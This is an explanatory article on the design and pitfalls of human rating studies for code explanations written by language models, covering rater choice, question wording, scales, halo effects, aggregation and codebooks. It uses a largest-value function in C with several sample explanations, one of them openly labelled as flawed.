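# Human ratings of code explanations written by language models: how the studies are designed and where they mislead

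## What is judged, and who judges it

A code explanation describes in ordinary language what a piece of code does, how it does it, or why someone wrote it that way. Programmers write explanations for their colleagues, usually as comments beside the code, and teachers write them for the worked examples in programming courses. Lekshmi-Narayanan, Oli and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Explaining Code Examples in Introductory Programming Courses* that a single explained example can take up to 30 minutes to produce, even with authoring software, so introductory courses offer few of them.

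Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce an explanation of almost any code in seconds. Since 2022, researchers have studied whether these explanations are good enough for students and working programmers, mostly by asking people to rate them. A rater reads the code and the explanation, then picks an answer on a fixed scale, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" that the explanation is accurate. How useful the rating is depends on which quality the rater had in mind and whether the rater was able to judge it.

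### One function and four explanations of it

The function below, in the programming language C, finds the largest number in an array, a row of values with numbered positions. It is shortened from one that Leinonen, Sarsa and colleagues gave to first-year students at the University of Auckland for *Comparing Code Explanations Created by Students and Large Language Models* (2023).

```c
int LargestValue(int values[], int length) {
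    int max = values[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < length; i++)
        if (values[i] > max)
            max = values[i];
    return max;
}
```

C numbers positions from 0, so `values[0]` is the first element. The function copies it into `max`, then goes through the remaining elements, replacing `max` whenever it finds a greater one. Given 3, 8 and 5, it starts with 3, replaces that with 8, keeps 8 when it reaches 5, and returns 8.

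Someone who had to explain this function could produce any of the following.

- The summary: "This function returns the largest value in an array of integers."
- The line-by-line account: "The function takes an array of integers and its length. It sets the variable max to the first element. It starts a counter i at 1 and repeats the next step while i is less than length, adding 1 to i each time. If the element at position i is greater than max, it copies that element into max. It returns max."
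- The concept list: "Arrays, for loops, if statements, comparison operators, updating a variable inside a loop, return values."
- The flawed account: "This function finds the largest value in an array. It begins by taking the first element as the largest so far, then works through the others one at a time. Whenever it meets an element smaller than the current maximum, that element becomes the new maximum. Once it has checked every element, it returns the result."

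The summary is almost word for word one that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote for Leinonen and colleagues. The concept list counts as an explanation because *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) treats function, concept and goal as three separate things that an explanation can be about. The flawed account has one wrong word, "smaller" where the code has "greater than", which a reader could not detect from the grammar. Anyone who followed it on 3, 8 and 5 would end up with 3, because the reversed comparison finds the smallest value.

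### Why researchers ask people

Programmers check code by running it on known inputs and comparing the outputs with the right ones. An explanation can't be run, so the nearest substitute is to turn it back into code. A language model writes a function from a student's explanation, and automatic tests show whether that function behaves like the original. The method comes from Smith and Zilles, and *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (Smith, Fowler and colleagues, 2025) describes and builds on it. Smith, Fowler and colleagues point out that the tests don't distinguish a correct line-by-line account from a correct statement of purpose, since both pass. The tests could also miss the error in the flawed account, because a capable model may well follow the account's opening sentence and write the comparison the right way round.

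Research on automatic code summarisation has relied more on word overlap. Scores such as BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR measure how many words or word sequences a generated text shares with a reference text, usually the original developer's comment. If the reference is "returns the largest value in the array", the false summary "returns the smallest value in the array" shares six of its seven words, while the accurate summary "finds the maximum of a list of integers" shares only "the". Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, add that the developer's comment may itself be poor, in which case a summary is no better for resembling it.

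Researchers still commonly use these scores. Of the 29 studies in the review *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), 22 reported at least one overlap score and 12 collected human ratings. Among the reviewed studies that compared the two, some of which looked at descriptions of code changes, four found a weak match and three found that scores and ratings rose and fell together. An overlap score is therefore sometimes a useful hint about quality, but researchers can only find out whether it is by collecting human ratings.

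Many researchers now use another language model as the judge. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) defends this choice by citing the strong correlation between such judges and human ratings, which still makes human judgment the underlying standard. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) checked three judge models against labels that 12 people with a background in software engineering gave to 24 explanations of program failures. Crupi and colleagues compared five models with nine human judges on 1,163 summaries, and the best model, GPT-4-turbo, agreed only moderately with the people. GPT-4-turbo is far behind current models, and a newer judge may match human ratings much more closely.

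### Five qualities that come apart

Correctness is whether an explanation's statements about the code are true. Completeness is whether the explanation covers every part of the code that it should. Ease is how readily a particular reader follows it. Usefulness is whether it helps that reader with their task, and learning is what the reader can do afterwards that they couldn't do before.

| | Correct | Complete | Easy | Useful to |
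|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | yes | purpose only | yes | a programmer deciding whether to use the function |
| Line-by-line account | yes | every line, no purpose | slow going | a beginner unsure what a for loop does |
| Concept list | yes | no | only for a reader who knows the terms | a student deciding what to revise |
| Flawed account | no | yes | yes | a reader who needs the purpose and ignores the rest |

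The table has no column for learning because learning is a change in the reader, not a property of the text. Researchers have to test readers to measure it, and they seldom do. Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants*, found that only eight of 31 studies on understanding code with GenAI assistants measured how people performed. Studies far more often measured perceptions such as clarity, accuracy and usefulness.

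Completeness depends on what the explanation ought to cover. None of the four mentions that the function breaks on an empty array, where there is no first element to copy. That is probably fine in a beginners' course. Fowler, Chen and Zilles (2021), in *How should we 'Explain in plain English'?*, interviewed 11 members of the computing education research community about marking such explanations, and none of those asked deducted marks for omitting a comparable special case. But a programmer looking for the cause of a crash might need to know only about the empty array.

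How useful the summary is depends on what information the reader already has. A function named `LargestValue` hardly needs the summary. If it were named `foo`, as in the exercises of Smith and colleagues, the summary would supply the one thing that takes some effort to work out.

Raters do not fully separate these qualities. Leinonen and colleagues asked students separately whether an explanation was easy to understand, whether it was an accurate summary, and whether its length was right. For the largest-value function, GPT-3's one-sentence summary came last among the model-written explanations. It scored 4.1 out of 5 for ease and 3.7 for accuracy, while the best-rated model explanation, a full paragraph, scored 4.2 and 4.5. Both are entirely correct. The students also marked the summary as a little too short, so they probably lowered its accuracy score for what it left out. With roughly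 70 ratings per explanation, the exact gap deserves little weight, but it does show that students asked about accuracy may rate completeness instead. Their scores measure perceived accuracy. Like the flawed account, the best-rated explanation states the purpose first and then smoothly narrates the loop.

Fluency, meaning how smoothly a text reads regardless of its accuracy, used to be a standard item on such questionnaires. Crupi and colleagues widened it to "fluency & understandability" because summaries by modern models or people are rarely badly written, so fluency alone doesn't help raters choose between them.

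### Line by line, or the purpose

Computing teachers were grading code explanations long before language models wrote any. In the usual exercise, students read a short piece of code and explain in plain English what it does. In *Not Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2006), Lister, Simon and colleagues sorted the answers with the SOLO taxonomy (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome), a general five-level scale for how a student's answer deals with the parts of a problem. Two of the levels are still used for code explanations. A multistructural answer covers all the parts without showing how they fit together, which for code usually means a line-by-line account. A relational answer joins the parts into a whole and states the code's purpose.

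The summary of the largest-value function is relational. The line-by-line account is multistructural because it never mentions that the result is the largest element. The concept list fits neither level. The flawed account gives a purpose and narrates the steps. Lister and colleagues counted answers that do both as relational, and *Explaining Code with a Purpose* (2024) applied the same rule. In Lister and colleagues' scheme, an answer at either level can be right or wrong, so the level alone doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

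Sorting real answers is harder than the definitions suggest. In *Reliably Classifying Novice Programmer Exam Responses using the SOLO Taxonomy*, a 2008 study by Clear, Whalley and colleagues, all three raters agreed on eight of 13 answers about a function that adds up an array, and on none of ten about a more intricate search function. They used a loose scheme that had grown to 18 codes. In the study by Smith and colleagues, two researchers used three categories (multistructural and correct, relational and correct, incorrect) and reached kappa values of 0.80 and 0.83 on two questions (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

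Teachers have tended to value the relational answer more. The exam paper that Clear and colleagues analysed offered more marks for stating the code's purpose than for describing each line. Teachers also tend to answer this way themselves. When Lister and colleagues asked about code that checks whether an array is in order, seven of eight educators gave the purpose, compared with a third of 108 students. Half of the students went through the steps. The wording of the question only partly explains why, because *Going SOLO to assess novice programmers* used a less ambiguous instruction and many students still answered multistructurally.

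All of Fowler and colleagues' interviewees wanted answers that were both relational and correct, but they disagreed about answers that were only one of the two. The code returned the position of the smallest value in a list. One interviewee gave full marks to a correct line-by-line account and none to "returns the smallest index in list x", an incorrect statement of the code's purpose. Another gave that statement a quarter of the marks and the line-by-line account none.

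This preference may not carry over to explanations written by language models. Teachers value a relational answer as evidence that the student who wrote it understands the code, and Lister and colleagues thought that a student who cannot give one is badly placed to write similar code. These reasons do not apply when a model writes the explanation for a student to read, and a beginner may need the steps. Leinonen and colleagues found that their students preferred detail, including line-by-line accounts, and suspected that instructors and students differ on what makes a good explanation.

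### Three kinds of rater

Lekshmi-Narayanan and colleagues sort the early evaluations by whether the judges were the researchers themselves (Sarsa and colleagues, 2022), students (MacNeil and colleagues, 2023; Leinonen and colleagues, 2023) or users of a tool (Chen and colleagues, 2023). Other experts, such as teachers and professional programmers, belong with the researchers because they can also read the code without relying on the explanation. Of the 31 studies that Qiao and colleagues reviewed, 13 drew on students, eight on researchers, six on professionals and three on educators.

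Experts can check whether an explanation is correct. A competent programmer who compares the flawed account with the code can see that "smaller" contradicts the `>` sign. However, when Lister and colleagues gave eight computing educators a loop that seems to count the elements two arrays have in common, but stops before it reaches the first position, five worked out the apparent purpose and two of those five then gave the wrong answer because they missed the early stop. Readers who recognise a familiar pattern are tempted to stop reading, and the first sentence of the flawed account supplies such a pattern. Experts are also poor judges of how easy an explanation is to follow, because the concept list is clear to somebody who learned the concepts twenty years ago.

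Students can judge whether an explanation was clear to them at least as well as any expert can. But students who need the explanation find the code hard to read, and checking whether the explanation is correct takes the same skill. They may also feel that everything was clear after reading a flawed explanation.

Tool users may be students or professionals. Unlike other raters, they wanted the explanation for something they were already doing, so they can report whether it helped. That report depends heavily on the task. A programmer who only wanted to know what `LargestValue` is for would be satisfied with the flawed explanation and never run into the mistake, but one who used it to rewrite the function in another language would end up with a function that returns the smallest value.

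## Writing the questions and choosing the scale

To collect ratings of the four explanations of `LargestValue`, researchers have to decide which qualities to ask about, how to word each question, and what kind of answer to accept. If the questions leave out a quality or mix it up with another, statistical analysis can't recover it later.

### Which qualities to ask about

Researchers have no agreed list of qualities to rate. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how people evaluate computer-generated text, cites an earlier count by Howcroft and colleagues, who found that 165 papers used 204 dimensions of quality, which reduced to 71 distinct ones. Some papers also used the same name for different things. Two studies that both report "clarity" may therefore have measured very different qualities, and readers can only tell if both studies include the questions they used.

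A long list of rating criteria can still omit accuracy. In *Evaluating the Quality of Code Comments Generated by Large Language Models*, Fan, Lekshmi Narayanan and colleagues (2024) had four experts rate comments that GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and human programmers wrote for Java programs. The eight criteria include jargon, vocabulary, level of detail and order of presentation, but not whether the comment is true. The flawed account of `LargestValue` would do well on most of them because it uses plain words, goes step by step and gives the purpose first. High scores on such criteria therefore support claims only about teaching style.

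In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) left ease of understanding out of their list of chatbot errors because they considered it too subjective. That makes sense when paid strangers judge answers meant for somebody else. But when students rate explanations meant for students, their subjective answer is what the researcher wants.

### One thing per question

In *Generative AI for Programming Education* (2023), Phung, Pădurean and colleagues had two tutors judge explanations of single lines in short Python programs. An explanation counted as "comprehensible" if it was easy to understand, had a readable format and contained nothing redundant. A clear but wordy explanation and a short, confusing one both get a "no", so the data don't show which fault an explanation had.

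Separate questions can distinguish explanations that might well get the same score on a single question about overall quality. In *The Behavior of Large Language Models When Prompted to Generate Code Explanations* (Oli, Banjade and colleagues, 2023), two graduate students answered yes or no to four questions about each of 200 explanations: whether it was correct (93% yes), whether it contained everything essential for understanding the code (82%), whether it was concise (58%), and whether it dealt with this particular code instead of the general algorithm (77%). When the prompt was "Can you summarize this code?", 43% of the explanations were complete and 93% were concise. When the prompt asked for a detailed explanation of the code's purpose, all were complete and 46% were concise. The 200 explanations came from more than a dozen prompts, so the percentages for each prompt are rough, but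 the gaps between these two are wide.

Negatively worded questions also confuse raters. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models*, asked ten programmers to rate explanations of faults in beginners' programs from 1 to 5. One question was "Does the explanation not contain unnecessary information?" A rater who finds the text padded has to answer no to a negative question, and some will pick the wrong end of the scale. "Which sentences could be removed without losing anything useful?" is easier to answer and more informative.

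### The form of the answer

Yes-or-no questions are quick to answer and suit defects that are either present or absent. But the answers don't record degree, so an explanation with one wrong word gets the same "no" for correctness as an explanation of some other function. For a quality such as completeness, raters also have to decide for themselves how much may be missing before the answer becomes "no".

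Fan and colleagues first used five-step ratings, which they came to regard as broad and subjective, and then switched to mostly yes-or-no items such as "Provide inline comments". None of the five-step items showed a significant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two of the new items did, one on placing comments within the code and the other on splitting the code into logical chunks, and both favoured GPT-4. But comparing six pairs of comment writers on eleven yes-or-no items makes 66 comparisons, of which about three would look significant by chance. Nine were significant, and the two differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were among the weaker ones.

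Five-step scales record mild reservations, provided that raters understand the steps in the same way. The middle step is usually the least reliable. For a question about completeness, *Play Favorites* (2025) defined it as about half the necessary information, or uncertainty about how much is right. Raters who found half the content missing therefore gave the same answer as raters who had no idea. A separate "I can't tell" option would distinguish them. If the scale is a slider preset to the middle, the middle ratings also include people who never moved it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the labelled ranges on a seven-step scale overlap, so a 3 means both "Very Bad" and "OK, but not good enough".

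Researchers can reduce this confusion by describing every level of the scale, though this takes work. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) wrote a rubric for feedback to students who had explained code in plain English. They planned four levels per criterion but settled on three because they couldn't reliably tell four apart. The three raters then did three practice rounds of 20 pieces of feedback each before rating the rest alone. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) used six described levels. An expert and a judge model rated the same 100 answers, choosing the same level in 55% of cases and the same or a neighbouring one in 92%. The comparison involves only one human, but it suggests that neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart even when each has a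 description.

Ranking avoids the problem of what a 4 means, and it forces raters to choose between explanations they would all have scored 5. But a ranking shows only relative quality, so the best of four false explanations still comes first. Chen and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Balse and colleagues had teaching assistants rank explanations of the errors in student programs. GPT-3.5's explanations had an average rank of 2.48, compared with 2.45 for the best human author, but half of its 30 explanations contained an incorrect statement.

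Choosing between two texts is easier than ranking several, but the number of pairs grows fast, from six for four explanations to 45 for ten. Like a ranking, a choice also doesn't show how good either text is. Hosking and colleagues compromised by showing two responses side by side and asking for a separate score for each. They relied on earlier research in which raters agreed most when they saw several texts for the same request and scored each one separately.

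Marking the incorrect sentence is the only form here that shows where an error is. In the flawed account, a rater would mark the third sentence and leave the other three. This requires more judgments per text. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator checked 100 summaries against their source documents and labelled 492 sentences as faithful, unfaithful or unclear. The method misses omissions, such as a missing warning about empty arrays, because there is no sentence to mark.

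### Five instruments compared

The last column of the table gives the place where a false statement would lower the score.

| Study and text judged | Published wording | Answer | Effect of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phung and colleagues: explanations of one line of a program | Correct: "correct information about the specific part"; complete: "complete information in the context of the whole program"; comprehensible: "easy to understand, presented in a readable format", nothing redundant | Yes or no; "overall" needs three yeses | "Correct" and "overall" become "no" |
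| Fan and colleagues: code comments for beginners | First round: "Explains programming concepts used"; "Helps identify coding mistakes beginners often make"; "Provides enough detail for comprehension"; "Makes relationships between code and behavior clearer"; "Breaks down complex tasks step-by-step"; "Avoids unnecessary technical jargon"; "Explains concepts before giving code specifics"; "Uses simple vocabulary appropriate for beginners" | Five steps; mostly yes or no in the second round | No item of its own |
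| Xu and colleagues: explanations of faults | "Is the explanation clear and easy to understand?"; "Does the explanation help in understanding and fixing the fault?"; "Does the explanation not contain unnecessary information?"; "Does the explanation directly address the fault?"; "Is the explanation technically correct?" | 1 to 5 | Lowers the last answer, if the rater notices |
| Van Mullem and colleagues: answers to students' questions | 5: "Covers all information in the Expected Answer or suggests an equivalent solution"; 3: main ideas present, with a few extra details or one core idea missing; 0: "Entirely unrelated, incorrect, or misleading" | One number, 0 to 5 | Lowers the same number as gaps and additions |
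| Chen and colleagues: feedback on students' explanations | "acknowledges what the student has done correctly"; "highlights key errors, misunderstandings, and omissions"; "offers students guidance that would improve their answer"; "avoids revealing the correct answer"; "part of a natural, conversational exchange" | 0, 1 or 2 for each, added up to 10 | A zero for false praise, a false alarm or a misleading suggestion |

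Van Mullem and colleagues' scale measures agreement with an expert's reference answer, which can differ from correctness. In their worked example, a student had converted angles to radians without storing the results. A model's answer pointed this out and added that the final distance should be rounded instead of cut off. The expert gave it 4 instead of 5 because of the addition, even though it was correct. The assignment asked for a rounded distance, and the student's code dropped the decimals. A teacher may have good reasons to give one hint at a time, but the score doesn't show whether an answer lost a point for an extra hint or a missing detail.

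Adding up separate scores can also hide a failure. Chen and colleagues found that feedback with 8 points or more was generally acceptable, but that a zero on any criterion made it unacceptable. Feedback with four twos and a zero would therefore reach 8 points and still be unacceptable. Reporting the lowest score next to the total would reveal such cases, as does Phung and colleagues' rule that every question must get a "yes".

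### When one impression colours every answer

Raters who like an explanation tend to score it well on everything, including qualities they haven't examined. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It also works in reverse, when one irritating feature lowers the scores for other qualities.

Hosking and colleagues found that one fault in a response can affect how raters judge the rest of it. They asked raters recruited online to look for ten kinds of error in summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides. As an attention check, some of the responses answered a different request from the one on the screen. This mismatch made them off topic but didn't make their facts any less true. The raters marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. The instructions had told raters to judge each kind of error separately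 where possible, so that instruction alone doesn't prevent the problem.

Asking one question at a time may help more. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) compared online workers who judged all criteria at once with workers who judged each criterion separately, on two sets of short texts. Scores for the different criteria were closer together when workers judged them all at once. Asking the questions separately requires either several readings of every text or several groups of raters.

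Without a second group, a researcher can look at the correlations between questions. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is high when explanations that score well on one question also score well on the other. Generous raters inflate every correlation by giving high marks throughout, so it helps to subtract each rater's own average first. A high correlation is still ambiguous, since careful authors may write explanations that are both true and clear, so the study also needs explanations that are true but hard to follow, or easy but false. The four explanations of `LargestValue` include both kinds, since only the flawed account is false, and only that account and the summary are easy. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, truth and ease correlate at −0.58. If the ratings of accuracy and ease correlate at 0.7 over the same four texts, the raters are in effect giving a single judgment in answer to both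 questions.

Fan and colleagues calculated the correlations among their eight criteria but did not print them, so a reader can't tell how many separate judgments the eight scores represent.

The order of the questions also affects the scores. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores followed the errors more closely when raters had just checked for errors than when they had never seen the error list. The overall question should therefore come before the detailed ones or go to different raters.

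### How confident wording hides errors

The same researchers tested whether tone affects the errors people report. They instructed models to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or with authority, and hid these instructions from the raters. The researchers then checked a sample of the responses themselves. Excluding refusals, the shares of responses with a factual error were as follows.

| Style of the response | Reported by raters | Found by the authors |
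|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters missed errors in every style, and their ranking of the styles by number of errors was the reverse of the authors' ranking. They reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which contained the most, so anyone choosing a style from the raters' reports would have chosen the worst one.

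The exact figures are uncertain. The authors checked about 60 responses in each style, so each percentage is based on perhaps six to fourteen errors, and they knew what they expected to find. In their first experiment, they also kept only the most common of four answers about each response, which drops any error that only one rater noticed. If they did the same here, part of the overall gap comes from how they counted errors, though that would not by itself reverse the order. The cautious responses were also shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why raters complained about them more.

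Overall scores were no more reliable. They fell sharply when a response refused the request but much less when it contained a factual error. They also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), and the flawed account never uses a word like "perhaps". None of the rated material was code, but the raters were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and a beginner who can't yet read a loop has no such easy check.

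### Questions a rater can check

The question "Is the explanation technically correct?" suits raters who are able to check. Xu and colleagues gave their raters substantial help: the faulty program, a corrected version and a failing test. Even so, the five programmers with one year's experience gave higher scores on all five questions than the five with three years' experience. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the critical judgment that comes with experience, but with five people in each group, a few lenient raters could produce the same pattern.

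Put to someone who can't check, the question yields perceived accuracy, a report of how trustworthy the text seemed. That is worth having in a study of trust. It is poor evidence of correctness, and it can err in both directions, as the Auckland students showed when they marked down a true sentence for accuracy. A researcher who wants to know about correctness can replace the question with several that have known answers:

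1. "The array holds 3, 8 and 5. According to the explanation, what is in `max` after the function has looked at the 8?"
2. "Now follow the code. What is in `max` at that point?"
3. "Copy the line of code that decides whether `max` changes, and the sentence that describes it. Do they agree?"
4. "Mark every sentence that the code contradicts."
5. "Which lines of code does the explanation leave out?"

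For the flawed explanation, the correct answers to the first two questions are 3 and 8, and the difference reveals the error. A rater who answers 8 to both probably missed the word "smaller", while one who answers 3 to both either trusted the explanation over the code or can't follow the code. Either rater could have given the explanation a 4 for accuracy.

These questions take longer to write and to answer, and each function needs its own set. Having to copy out the deciding line also makes a rater read it more closely than a student in a hurry would. The answers therefore show whether readers can find the error when a question makes them look closely, and probably overstate how often they would notice it unprompted.

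### What the average hides

Suppose ten people rate the accuracy of four explanations from 1 to 5. The numbers are invented, and the fourth explanation is the summary with an added warning about empty arrays.

| Explanation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed account | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3.4 |
| Concept list | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Summary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4.9 |
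| Summary with warning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4.9 |

The first two means are both 3.4, but the ratings are distributed differently. Everyone found the concept list middling, whereas four people saw the error in the flawed account and six did not, and nobody rated that account near 3.4. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.5 for the concept list and about 2 for the flawed account. The split is easy to see from the number of people who gave each rating. The median, the middle value once the ratings are in order, is more misleading than the mean here because it is 5 for the flawed account, which hides the low ratings from the four people who saw the error.

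Such splits occurred when Chen and colleagues' raters judged whether feedback acknowledged what the student had got right. Depending on the pair, two raters differed by the full two points on 14% to 21% of the messages, and by one point on only 5% to 11%. The published score is the median of the three ratings, so a zero and two twos become a two. If the rater who gave the zero had noticed false praise, taking the median discards the most useful of the three ratings.

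The last two rows of the table show a ceiling effect. Nearly everyone gave the top mark, so the scale can't show whether one summary is better than the other. Phung and colleagues' results show a similar pattern on two of their three questions. The tutors judged 100% of ChatGPT's explanations complete, 98% of GPT-4's and 100% of those by human tutors. For comprehensibility, the figures were 94%, 96% and 100%. Only the correctness ratings differed much, at 76%, 88% and 92%. Without that question, the study would have found almost no difference between ChatGPT and a human tutor.

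A ceiling also distorts agreement statistics. Almost all the feedback in Chen and colleagues' study got a 2 for conversational tone, and each pair of raters gave the same score more than 90% of the time. Yet kappa was only 0.24 to 0.46, because it corrects for chance agreement, and raters who nearly always give a 2 would nearly always agree by chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the question may no longer be worth asking, since current models rarely fail it. Hosking and colleagues dropped fluency from their second experiment for the same reason.

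For questions that still matter, one fix is to add steps at the top of the scale. Chen and colleagues recommend finer steps there, where most of their scores fell, but they had already given up a four-level scale because they couldn't apply it reliably. Using harder code often works better, since weak explanations are more likely to fail on it. Asking raters to choose between explanations directly is also often better. The ten raters who gave the two summaries identical scores might nearly all prefer the one with the warning if they saw both side by side.

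## Authors and experts as raters

Researchers can get explanations rated most quickly by doing it themselves, because they don't have to recruit raters. How much a reader can conclude from their ratings depends on what they counted as an error and whether they rated the explanations separately.

### Four programs and 174 lines

Sarsa, Denny and colleagues (2022) carried out one of the earliest evaluations of this kind in *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations with Large Language Models*. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and four short Python programs from introductory teaching. One program returns the fine for driving at a given speed, one averages the numbers that a user types in, and one converts amounts between currencies. The fourth is FizzBuzz, a common exercise that prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5 and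 "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both.

The researchers gave Codex each program followed by a request for a step-by-step explanation and the number 1, so that the model continued with a numbered list. Five runs per program produced 20 explanations with 174 lines in total. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, to 0 because they wanted precise rather than creative explanations.

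All four authors then went through the explanations together, checking whether each one covered every part of the code and whether each line of the explanation was correct. They were strict so as not to inflate the results. They counted a line as wrong if it said "less than or equal to x" when the code tested for "less than x", or if it rendered `elif`, Python's "otherwise, if", as a plain "if". They were lenient only when an explanation didn't mention that a variable gets its starting value.

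The `elif` rule may seem pedantic, but it can matter. FizzBuzz amounts to the following, where `n % 3` is the remainder after dividing n by 3:

```python
if n % 15 == 0:
    print("FizzBuzz")
elif n % 3 == 0:
    print("Fizz")
elif n % 5 == 0:
    print("Buzz")
else:
    print(n)
```

Given 15, the program prints "FizzBuzz" and skips the remaining conditions. Someone who followed an explanation that used a plain "if" for every condition would print "FizzBuzz", "Fizz" and "Buzz". In the speeding program the same mistake is harmless, because the function ends as soon as it returns a fine. The rule counts both as incorrect, so only some of the lines marked incorrect would mislead a student.

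Of the 20 explanations, 18 (90%) covered all the code, and 117 of the 174 lines (67.2%) were correct. Most errors concerned comparisons and branches. Codex often explained `speed > 100` as "if speed is less than 100", the same kind of reversal as in the flawed account of `LargestValue`. The explanations also repeatedly described the program as ending on a certain input, when only a loop ended and the remaining lines still ran.

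Discussing the lines together helped the four authors catch errors, because if one noticed a reversed comparison, the others could confirm it by looking at the line. But joint judgment produces a single verdict per line and no measure of agreement, so readers can't tell how often the authors disagreed or deferred to one another. The authors also worked out what counted as a correct line as they went along, so they may have judged the early and late explanations by slightly different standards.

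### Lines, explanations and programs

At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer each time. Comparison and branching errors appeared in all five explanations of two programs, while all five explanations of the currency converter had no errors. The 174 lines therefore amount to far fewer than 174 independent cases. If the five explanations of each program were exact copies, the study would contain about 35 different lines. The usual 95% margin of error around 67.2% is 7 percentage points for 174 independent lines and about 16 points for 35.

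Even the wider margin is too narrow, because the lines come from only four programs. If the converter accounted for a quarter of the lines, leaving it out would have lowered the result to 56%. The choice of material mattered just as much in *Using Large Language Models to Enhance Programming Error Messages* (2022), where Codex's explanations of Python error messages were right 11% of the time for one message and 83% for another. Sarsa and colleagues would have learned more from twenty programs with one explanation each than from four programs with five each.

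Some later papers also misstate what the 67.2% measures, which is the share of explanations of individual lines that were correct. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, which two of the original authors co-wrote, gives it as how often Codex's explanations were correct, and Oli and colleagues cite it as the correctness "of the generated explanations". Both wordings suggest that two thirds of the explanations were correct, but at most half were, since all ten explanations of two programs contained errors. *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* (2023) accurately reports that nearly 70% of the explanations of individual lines were correct. Sarsa and colleagues themselves conclude that the explanations covered 90% of the code, although 90% is the share of explanations that covered all of it.

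The error rate depends heavily on whether a study counts lines or whole explanations. If errors had fallen on lines independently, only about 3% of nine-line explanations would have been entirely correct. Because the errors clustered, at least a quarter of the 20 explanations were. Many texts can also contain errors even when few individual statements are wrong. *Between the Commits* (2026), which used AI models to score AI responses from coding sessions, found errors in about 6% of the checkable factual components but in roughly one in four or five whole responses. Students usually read an explanation as a whole, so a study that counts lines should also report how many explanations had no incorrect line.

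### How a codebook takes shape

A codebook is a list of labels with definitions that lets several people sort the same material in the same way. Sarsa and colleagues' rules for a correct line were a small codebook. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) describe how they built a larger one. They gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and labelled its answers sentence by sentence. These answers include advice and new code as well as explanations.

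Two of the authors first labelled five answers separately and took notes, which they grouped into four themes: correctness, consistency with the human answer, comprehensiveness and conciseness. They then tested and revised the codes over several rounds. They measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is related to Cohen's kappa but works with more than two raters.

| Round | Answers labelled | Agreement (kappa) | Codes after revision |
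|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and first draft | 5 | not measured | 24 |
| First test | 20 new ones | 0.45 | 21 |
| Second test | 10 of the same 20 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Final test | 20 new ones | 0.83 | 19 |

After the first test, the two authors merged overlapping codes, rewrote ambiguous definitions and added codes for problems they had missed. The rise to 0.79 is probably partly due to memory, because they had already labelled and discussed those ten answers. The 0.83 is better evidence because it comes from new answers. They then divided the remaining answers, roughly 470, and each labelled a share alone. The whole process took about 216 person-hours, or 25 minutes per answer.

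Most of the published labels therefore come from a single reader. The final test justifies this only if its 20 answers were typical and both authors kept applying the definitions the same way afterwards. They could have checked by exchanging a few dozen answers at the end. The 0.83 also covers all the codes together, so good agreement on repetition, which is easy to spot, could hide poor agreement on conceptual errors. Kabir and colleagues chose Fleiss's kappa because a passage could have several labels at once, but the standard version also assumes one label per item. *Measuring agreement among several raters* extends it to items with several labels. It is simpler to calculate a separate kappa for each code.

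### What the 52% includes

Kabir and colleagues found that 52% of the answers contained at least one error. They distinguished four kinds of error, which could occur together in one answer. Of the incorrect answers, 54% had conceptual errors, meaning ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. For example, a user asked how to use public and private access modifiers, and ChatGPT described the benefits of encapsulation. Such an answer counts as incorrect even if every sentence in it is true. Factual errors occurred in 36% of the incorrect answers, code errors in 28%, and wrong terms in 12%. One wrong term was the heading "perl" above Python code, a mistake few readers would reject an answer for.

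The 52% figure also depends on the mix of questions. The researchers picked similar numbers of popular, average and unpopular questions, and about half dated from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. ChatGPT's answers contained errors for 45% of the popular questions and 58% of the unpopular ones, and for 47% of the older questions and 58% of the newer ones. Programmers who mostly ask about common problems would have come across errors in fewer than 52% of answers.

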